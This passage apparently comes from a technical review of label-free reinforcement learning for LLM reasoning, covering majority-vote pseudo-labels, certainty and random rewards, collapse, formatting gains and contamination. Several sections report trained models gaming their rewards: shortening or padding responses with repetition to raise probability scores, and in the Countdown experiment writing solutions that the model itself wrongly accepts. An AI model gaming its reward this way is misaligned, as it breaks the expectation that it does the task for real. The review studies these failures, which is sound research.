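*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* extends the idea to free text by training the model to lower its semantic entropy. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 33.7% to 51.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B's score from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro.

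TTRL works on AIME 2024 even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial pseudo-labels were right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the individual rewards, 92% of which were still correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, most of the other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

The 92% overstates how useful the rewards are. The model answered about 13% of these questions correctly, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. The rewards also differ in how strongly they affect training. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions. At that share, each rollout giving the most frequent answer has an advantage of 2.24, and every other rollout has −0.45. When the pseudo-label is wrong, the correct rewards therefore have the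 weaker effect, while the stronger effect reinforces a wrong answer.

### How the favoured answer takes over

He and colleagues worked out where such updates lead. They start from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. With majority voting, $r$ is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability $p$ now, a full step to the optimum gives it

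$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose $\beta=1$, the majority answer starts with probability 0.40, and the second most common answer starts with probability 0.35.

| Full steps | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
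| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is right. He et al. call this process sharpening because it moves probability towards answers the model already favours.

Their theorem states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 under two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must make progress. For the second assumption, the theorem asks only that the probability rise each time, but this isn't quite enough, since a probability could rise by smaller and smaller amounts and level off at 0.6. The proof uses a stronger condition, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum. Near the end, each update then multiplies the remaining gap, $1-p$, by at most

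$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

For full steps, with $\eta=1$, this is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta=1$. With $\eta=0.1$ it is 0.94, so convergence is much slower.

The calculation also treats the current policy as the reference at each step. If the original model remained the reference, the probability in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice this makes little difference, because the penalties are very small. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=0.005$ for their main runs, and with that value the optimum is practically 1 after one full step.

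To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts, often eight, so chance can change the majority answer when two answers are about equally common.

The mathematics is similar for certainty rewards. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy, that rewarding self-certainty, low token entropy or high log-probability lowers the policy's entropy. We can't tell from any of these results whether the favoured answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can win the reward and gain a larger share of the vote each round. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement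 Learning* noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when pseudo-labels are reliable.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

If training only sharpens, it should rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one on the question it trains on. He and colleagues tested this on 25 random problems from MATH-500. For each problem, they trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 rounds, with average log-probability as the reward, and checked its greedy (zero-temperature) answer.

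The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it started with. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually right, and in earlier tests certainty was only weakly able to rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question.

A net gain of one problem in 25 is hard to reconcile with the gains of 20 or 30 points from TTRL. Sharpening alone can't explain those gains. A model that converged on its initial majority answer to every question would score no more than its initial majority vote. But on AMC, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples, and after TTRL it averaged 68.1% with a single sample. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (He and colleagues'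 text places this test on AIME 2024, but the trained models' scores are the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

The theorem applies to one question in isolation, but a network uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update on one question can change the majority answer on another. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL improves the model's ability to solve problems. TTRL may instead teach the model something simpler that helps on every question, such as finishing its answers.

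### Better reasoning or better formatting?

Mathematics benchmarks usually require the final answer in a marked box, so that a program can find it. A response that solves the problem but omits the box, or runs out of space before reaching it, counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues separated these failures from incorrect answers by checking the answers Qwen2.5-3B gave on MATH-500 during training with a certainty reward.

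| Number of responses | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| **All right answers** | 291 | 289 | 261 |

After 20 steps, the benchmark score had risen by 28 problems, but the number of right answers had fallen by two. The whole gain came from formatting. By step 40, the model was answering 30 fewer problems correctly than at the start. (The paper swaps the totals for step 40 and gives 235 right answers, which exaggerates the loss.)

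Other results support this. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues used scored 0.2% on GSM8K and mostly wrote repetitive text. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%, and a model can't learn that much arithmetic from its own certainty. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* also reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models started at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, which made the gains look large.

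Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap would be much larger if mathematics were the main obstacle. The model's responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After TTRL on those problems, its responses averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. The model could evidently solve many of these problems before training but didn't get to a usable answer.

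A better prompt can correct some of these failures without any training. In an online critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat showing the model a few worked examples. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. That is a large part of the gain reported for several training methods on this model.

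### Training on wrong answers

He et al. tested whether accurate rewards matter by making them inaccurate. They sampled 64 answers to each of about 17,000 problems and picked 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems with majority voting. One or two of the pseudo-labels happened to be right in a few early steps, but none were right after step 100. The model became steadily more certain of its wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

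They saw something similar when they trained the model on one problem at a time. For the six problems they used, the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, yet two other problems went from wrong to right. The same two had also done so in the 25-problem test, so they were already known to respond to sharpening, and the result can't show how often such transfer happens.

He and colleagues suggest that sharpening the model on one problem also sharpens it on others, which helps wherever the answer it already favours is right. Formatting could also contribute, because a majority reward favours responses that reach a readable answer, even a wrong one. Either way, correct pseudo-labels can't have caused the improvement. The result comes from one small model and very few problems. He and colleagues also found that training sets of 512 or more led to collapse.

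### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and assigned rewards at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500. The paper's first version lists the gains for several kinds of reward.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers used as labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
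| Format only | 13.8 |

Rewarding majority-vote answers comes within 2 points of rewarding correct answers, but random rewards come within 8, so matching training with an answer key is not a demanding test on this model. If the effects simply add up, an informative signal adds 5.7 points to what random rewards achieve. A reward for format alone yields only about half the gain from majority voting, so formatting doesn't explain all of that gain.

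Random rewards can improve a model, even though they should push each response up as often as down. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in clipping, which is GRPO's limit on how much each update can change the policy. With a typical setting, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20% in the direction of the push. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit never stops an upward push, because a 20% rise would take the probability to 1.08, above the maximum of 1. It does stop downward pushes once the probability falls to 0.72. For a token with probability 0.02, the limit applies in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016. Over many random pushes, probable tokens therefore tend to become more probable.

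In Qwen2.5-Math, this seems to strengthen the model's tendency to reason by writing computer code. The model can't run the code, but answers that use it are right more often. The share of answers that use code rose from about 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article about the paper.

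*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likens training on random rewards with clipping to entropy minimisation, because both mainly change the model's entropy. Random rewards may therefore produce the same sharpening as certainty rewards through a different mechanism, so they are not a neutral control. They do show that the gain doesn't require any information about which rollout is better.

Whether training raises or lowers entropy may not matter much. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 when trained only to raise its entropy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such training eventually collapses. Still, if both raising and lowering entropy improve the same model on the same test, gains on that test are poor evidence that certainty is a good training signal.

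### Memorised questions

The model may also have seen the benchmark before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards led to stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

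*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internal workings and argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model learned to solve without memorising the answer would also meet that definition, so the classification can't show that memorisation caused the gains.

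*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* offers the best reply to the contamination argument. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data strictly filtered to exclude the test questions. Minimising entropy on a single unlabelled question for about ten steps improved the model in mathematics, logic and coding. Memorised answers can't explain this improvement. A model also can't learn much mathematics from one question in ten steps, so the training probably brought out abilities it already had.

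A third explanation is that stronger models improve more easily under random rewards because fewer of their rollouts are wrong, so the rewards reinforce fewer errors. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this on two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a short further stage of training. Both learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The number of rewarded wrong rollouts was identical, so it can't explain the difference, and what the model had already learned must matter in some other way. *Checking the Checkers* treats the debate as unresolved, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

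### Other model families

Qwen models are unusual in how much they can improve even with inaccurate rewards, so results from other families are better evidence of whether accuracy matters. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Majority voting works much better. Besides the 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues report the following results on the same benchmark.

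| Model | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 52.4 |

The strongest evidence that the signal's accuracy contributes to the improvement is that the Llama models improved with a reward that is often right but generally not with a random one. The comparison isn't clean, because Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions and didn't count how many of the new right answers were just better formatted. Mistral-Nemo's score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.8% to zero.

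The evidence that certainty rewards work is thinner outside Qwen. Zhao and colleagues report gains for Llama and OLMo models, but Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimisation helped Llama-3.1-8B less than Qwen2.5 in mathematics, and suggest that Llama was less capable to begin with. They also tested Qwen2.5 on predicting what a particular person values, a task where confidence is a poor guide to quality. The model did badly without labelled examples, and minimising entropy did not help.

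## Why do the gains reverse, and what delays it?

Rewarding a model for certainty or for agreement among its answers usually improves it at first and harms it later. He et al. observed both stages in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once rewarding its most common answer to each problem (majority voting) and once rewarding correct answers, and tested both versions on three competitions. Early in training, majority voting worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which researchers call collapse.

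They also varied the training settings for majority voting and four certainty rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed at around step 1,000, after about four passes through the problems.

Sharpening alone doesn't explain the reversal, since it would leave accuracy at the level of the initial majority vote, which is normally higher than a single sample's. Yet in fully collapsed runs, fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Updates on some questions must therefore be changing the majority answers to others, this time for the worse.

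### How optimising a signal spoils it

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a certainty reward first raises accuracy and then drives it toward zero. A model has three possible answers to a question, and the right one has a self-certainty score between those of the two wrong ones. Here the scores are 0, 1 and 2. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\theta s}$, where $s$ is its score and $\theta$ grows as training goes on, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The last column adds the AUROC of the score at each stage.

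| $\theta$ | Common wrong answer (score 0) | Right answer (score 1) | Rare wrong answer (score 2) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Accuracy rises from 19% to about 51% while training removes the common wrong answer. But the rare wrong answer becomes more likely throughout training and eventually replaces the right one. Although each answer's score stays the same, the signal goes from nearly perfect to far worse than chance because the low-scoring wrong answers have disappeared. An AUROC measured before training therefore applies only to the answers the untrained model tends to write.

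The example proves only that such a reversal is possible. In a real run by Lu and colleagues with self-certainty as the reward, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, checked whether certainty still separated right answers from wrong ones after training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes programs. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model had become more certain of both its right and its wrong programs, and the certainty scores of the two groups overlapped more than in a model trained on actual test results. A comparison with the same model before training would be cleaner, but the result fits the idea that rewarding certainty gradually makes it a worse guide to correctness.

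### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

Collapse takes different forms because each reward has its own loopholes. One of the five rewards that He and colleagues tested was the raw probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. The model learned to write very short answers because this product shrinks as a response gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, a 20-token response gets a reward of 0.36 and a 200-token response gets 0.00004.

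Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but favors repetitive responses. Suppose a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −0.30. If the model then repeats itself for another 200 tokens, which are easy to predict and average −0.02, the overall average rises to −0.16. The model filled its responses with repetition when the reward was average log-probability or token entropy.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the problems. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward short or repetitive text. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is a less aggressive reward than probability.

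Other experiments contradict that ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, and self-certainty was often the worst of their three rewards. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent.

| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
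| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance generally declines after about 20 steps. This holds fairly well for self-certainty, except in the mathematics model, which was still improving at step 80. With token entropy, the gains on MATH-500 lasted longer. But on AIME 2025, a harder test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 61.5% at step 20 to 30.8% at step 80.

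The length limits may explain this difference. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. A reward that shortens reasoning helps the model finish within a tight limit, which can hide a loss of ability. This benefit is smaller when the limit is higher.

### Fewer second thoughts

Zhang and colleagues also tracked 14 words, such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", that often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. These words tend to come at points of high entropy, so rewarding certainty discourages them. During 80 steps of training on self-certainty, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034.

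Some of this loss is useful. Before training, the model found the right value for a product of sines, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but then tried other methods until it ran out of space. After 80 steps of training on token entropy, however, it added up $5x+7x-12x-8x-5x$ in a polynomial division to get $-5x$ instead of $-13x$, and gave its answer without checking.

The lost words can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-4B, their frequency was 0.044 at both step 20 and step 80 of training on self-certainty, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell by five points between those steps. Checking can also turn into repetition. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model trained on self-certainty repeatedly listed the divisors of 284 but left out 142, which it had just calculated. Its average self-certainty in that response was 101.6, compared with 93.7 when an earlier checkpoint solved the same problem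 correctly.

### Does the pattern hold for code?

Since majority voting doesn't suit programs, Jin and colleagues tested only certainty rewards, including the gap between the two most probable tokens. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
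| Average log-probability | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |

Training on test results reached 15.4% at step 100 without collapsing. The early gains from certainty rewards were therefore competitive, but they didn't last. In a version with longer responses, even random rewards reached 15.2%, while the best of the four certainty rewards reached 14.5%.

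Jin and colleagues report that responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while training on test results kept them at about 5,300. In their more detailed results, however, three of the rewards failed the other way, and responses grew to the limit of about 8,200 tokens. With fewer rollouts, the same rewards produced short responses. The direction of failure evidently depends on small changes in training.

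The decline also appeared in a coding model with 7 billion parameters, but Qwen3-4B was an exception. It scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty, against 34.6% when trained on test results, and the advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer version of the benchmark, the two methods were almost equal. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can avoid severe collapse, but size alone can't explain the exception, because the larger 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

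Stopping early limits the damage. Jin and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on self-certainty for 50 steps, then switched to training on test results. Within 40 more steps it reached 15.1%, close to what it reached when trained on test results from the start. When they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0%. But when the model was first trained on token entropy instead, it recovered to 14.8% even after the late switch, so collapse isn't always permanent.

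### Batch size, rollouts, temperature and penalties

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting, changing one setting at a time. By default, they used 64 questions per update, eight rollouts per question, a temperature of 1.0 and no penalty for diverging from the starting model.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| One question per update | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 16 rollouts per question | Collapse within 220 steps |
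| 32 rollouts per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| Temperature 0.6 or 0.8 | Less stable |
| Temperature 1.2 | Stable for longer, but lower peak accuracy |
| Penalty with $\beta=0.005$ | Collapse about 40 steps later |

The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because the model has had far more training than in 20 ordinary steps. Each step collects answers to 64 questions, so using one question per update means 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in 20 steps. The later updates in each step also rely on rewards computed before the model changed, and He et al. attribute the result to these outdated rewards.

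More rollouts speed up collapse, even though they make the majority vote more reliable. With more rollouts, the most frequent answer is less likely to vary by chance, so successive updates push more consistently in the same direction. With eight rollouts or fewer, training stayed stable throughout the pass through the problems.

The penalty's weak effect is expected because the optimal policy at such a small $\beta$ still gives the majority answer almost all the probability. A much stronger penalty would keep the model closer to its starting point but would also limit its gains.

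The effect of these settings depends on the reward. He and colleagues found that self-certainty was much less sensitive to the number of rollouts and the size of the updates, though it also improved the model less. A temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for the other certainty rewards. But in Jin and colleagues' code experiments, all four rewards ended with lower accuracy at 1.2 than at 0.8, which fits poorly with their own advice to use a high temperature. Using 8 or 12 rollouts instead of 16 clearly raised final accuracy only for self-certainty, from 9.3% to more than 14%, and those runs lasted only 70 or 80 steps, while the default lasted 200. For the other three rewards, final accuracy was about the same or lower.

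One of their comparisons separates the effect of the reward from that of doing more updates on each batch. When they used each batch of responses for three rounds of updates instead of one, final accuracy fell from 13.9% to 8.3% with token entropy as the reward. With test results as the reward and a different clipping setting, it rose from 15.4% to 17.7%.

### Small training sets

Training set size mattered more than most other settings. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. For the three smallest sets, the result held across three random seeds.

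With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times and soon gave the same answer in nearly every rollout. He and colleagues think that it learned isolated facts about those problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model's divergence from its starting point was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That difference is modest, given that the first run was stable and the second collapsed.

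A simpler explanation comes from how GRPO works. When all the rollouts for a question agree, they receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the question no longer affects the model. If the training set is small, the rollouts soon agree on nearly every question, and training almost stops by itself. In a large set, the rollouts continue to disagree on some questions, and training on any of these can change the model's answers to others.

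This makes training on the test questions themselves safer than it sounds, since many tests are small. Training with majority voting on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved Qwen3-1.7B-Base until its performance levelled off, and the model also improved on AIME 2024. Some of the large gains that Zuo and colleagues reported for TTRL came from tests of this size. However, MATH-500, where they reported some of their largest gains, is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse.

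Small training sets don't prevent the decline with every reward. Jin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test. Response length held steady until about step 70, much later than with the full training set. Accuracy still fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward, but stayed at about 14% with token entropy. The safe limit of 128 problems applies to majority voting on mathematics in one small model, and may differ for other rewards, tasks or models.

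### Rewarding only consistent certainty

A response can have high average certainty and still contain uncertain passages, so Lu and colleagues designed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) to require certainty throughout. The method sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread across the sorted list. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows. A response receives a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise. SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions where all the rewards are equal.

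They trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on about 7,400 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on 12 mathematics and science tests. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the other methods had the advantage of using the checkpoint that performed best on a labelled validation set.

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | Correct answers |
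|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF maintained its gains and outperformed plain self-certainty on all three models. On the two Qwen models, it even outperformed training on correct answers. SIF can't identify correct answers better than an answer key does, so part of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps the length or form of the responses. Near the end of training, the responses SIF kept were only 2.2 points more accurate than the full set.

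Simpler versions of the idea failed. With 40% of the responses discarded at random, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 72.7% and then fell to 15.1%. Rewarding the two responses with the highest average self-certainty raised the peak to 75.9%, but accuracy ended at 6.1%.

In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, removing the windows from SIF seemed to lower the score by only half a point. With eight responses, beating three-quarters of the other seven on average self-certainty means being in the top two, so this version used the same reward as the second failure. Training with that reward collapsed later on, but this separate experiment ended after 40 steps, too early to show whether the windows prevent collapse. Lu and colleagues also ran each of the simpler versions only once, and SIF's longest runs lasted just 115 steps.

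*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) also trains selectively. It introduces harder problems gradually and ignores rollouts when there is no majority answer. It reports consistent improvements in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

### Buying a few labels

Filtering can't correct a confident mistake, because such a mistake scores well on the model's own signals. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes obtaining correct answers to a small number of training questions and using pseudo-labels for the rest. The difficulty is choosing that small number of questions.

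The paper measures the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages in the update. In the earlier example, five samples gave the answer 12, two gave 15 and one gave 9. Majority voting gives each sample that answered 12 an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others −1.29. If the right answer is 15, a correct label changes the advantage to 1.73 for the samples that answered 15 and −0.58 for the rest, so the update now favours 15 and discourages 12. If 12 is right, the label changes nothing and the money spent on it is wasted.

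A label is also less useful if none of the samples is right. All the rewards are then zero, so the label stops the model from reinforcing its mistake but can't move it towards a better answer. Labels are most useful when the majority answer is wrong but some samples are right. Calculating how useful a label would be requires the correct answer, so the learner has to predict this before requesting the label. Choosing the questions with the most disagreement would miss cases where nearly all the samples share the same mistake.

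### Checking a finished answer

Another way to get a more dependable reward is to have the model check its answer. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 make 49 as $4\times6+25$. Finding such an expression can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and was then prompted to check that the expression used every number exactly once and reached the target, and to finish with a verdict of true or false.

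He and colleagues describe the reward ambiguously. In one place they write that an exact scoring program determined whether expressions were correct, and in another they call the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". Their results suggest that the model's verdict was the reward. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200 before recovering to above 0.5, and the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. If the program had supplied the reward, every reward would have been right and the wording of the checking prompt wouldn't have mattered. The program probably supplied the reward only in a comparison run and otherwise just monitored training.

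On that reading, the experiment uses no labels, and the verdict is close to a yes-or-no version of P(True). Both models reached higher accuracy with the verdict as the reward than with average log-probability. The share of correct solutions kept rising even as the verdicts became less reliable. A version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, and it learned with either prompt.

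He and colleagues class this as an external reward, like running a program or checking a formal proof. But a proof checker stays equally reliable as the model changes, while here the model being trained also judges the solutions. The temporary fall in reward accuracy suggests that the model learned for a while to write solutions that it wrongly accepted. Countdown solutions are also unusually easy to check. When a model believes a wrong answer to a factual question, it has no calculation to correct it.

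## How capable must a model be to learn from its own uncertainty?

Majority voting can teach a model the right answer to a question only if that answer wins the vote. It doesn't need half of the samples, just more than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 15% of the time. On a second question, the right answer has 10% and the most common wrong one has 25%. If all the other answers differ from one another, the right answer wins this often:

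| Samples | Right 30%, top wrong answer 15% | Right 10%, top wrong answer 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 67% | 15% |
| 64 | 97% | 2% |

With eight samples, voting helps a little even on the second question, because it eliminates answers that appear only once and the right answer can still get the most votes by chance. With 64 samples, the vote is almost certain to be wrong.

Real models face both kinds of question. He et al. measured the voting accuracy of two untrained models on competition mathematics. Increasing the number of samples from 32 to 1,024 lowered accuracy from 38.4% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and raised it from 49.2% to 50.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The changes are small, but they go in the directions we would expect if a wrong answer narrowly leads on more questions for the weaker model.

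The share of samples an answer needs to win the vote also changes during training. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) puts it at about 10% for a weak model, whose answers are scattered, and at up to 50% once the answers concentrate. Since training on votes concentrates the answers, a right answer that falls behind early becomes less likely to win later.

### Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

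*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* tests the effect of size most directly by training four Qwen2.5 base models in the same way. It compares training with an answer key to training with the two label-free methods already described, Intuitor (self-certainty) and TTRL (majority vote). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Parameters | Before | Correct answers | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
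|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 |
| MATH-500 | 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 63.8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 26.4 | 25.1 | 0.7 | 26.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 55.3 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 73.3 | 66.5 | 26.6 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 81.5 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

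On MATH-500, the gap between training without correct answers and training with them shrinks as the model grows. From the smallest model to the largest, majority voting trails training on correct answers by 33.8, 3.8, 0.6 and 0.2 points, and self-certainty trails it by 13.0, 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6 points.

The smallest model could learn from correct answers but not from its own votes. According to the paper, its early rollouts often contained no right answer, so the pseudo-labels were wrong. After training on votes, it scored only 7.6% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so it had probably stopped producing readable answers rather than just learned wrong ones. Its GSM8K score after this training is identical to the untrained model's to two decimal places. That is hard to believe, since the trained model scores zero on MATH-500, and it may be a copying error.

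These results don't establish a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lower MATH-500 score before training, 3.8%, and still reached 53.6%. It already solved 55.3% of the GSM8K problems, so it was clearly better at mathematics than 3.8% suggests, and much of its gain probably came from formatting. Zhao and colleagues measured the same base model at 0.2% on GSM8K. A starting score can therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model's ability, so it is a poor guide to whether label-free training will work.

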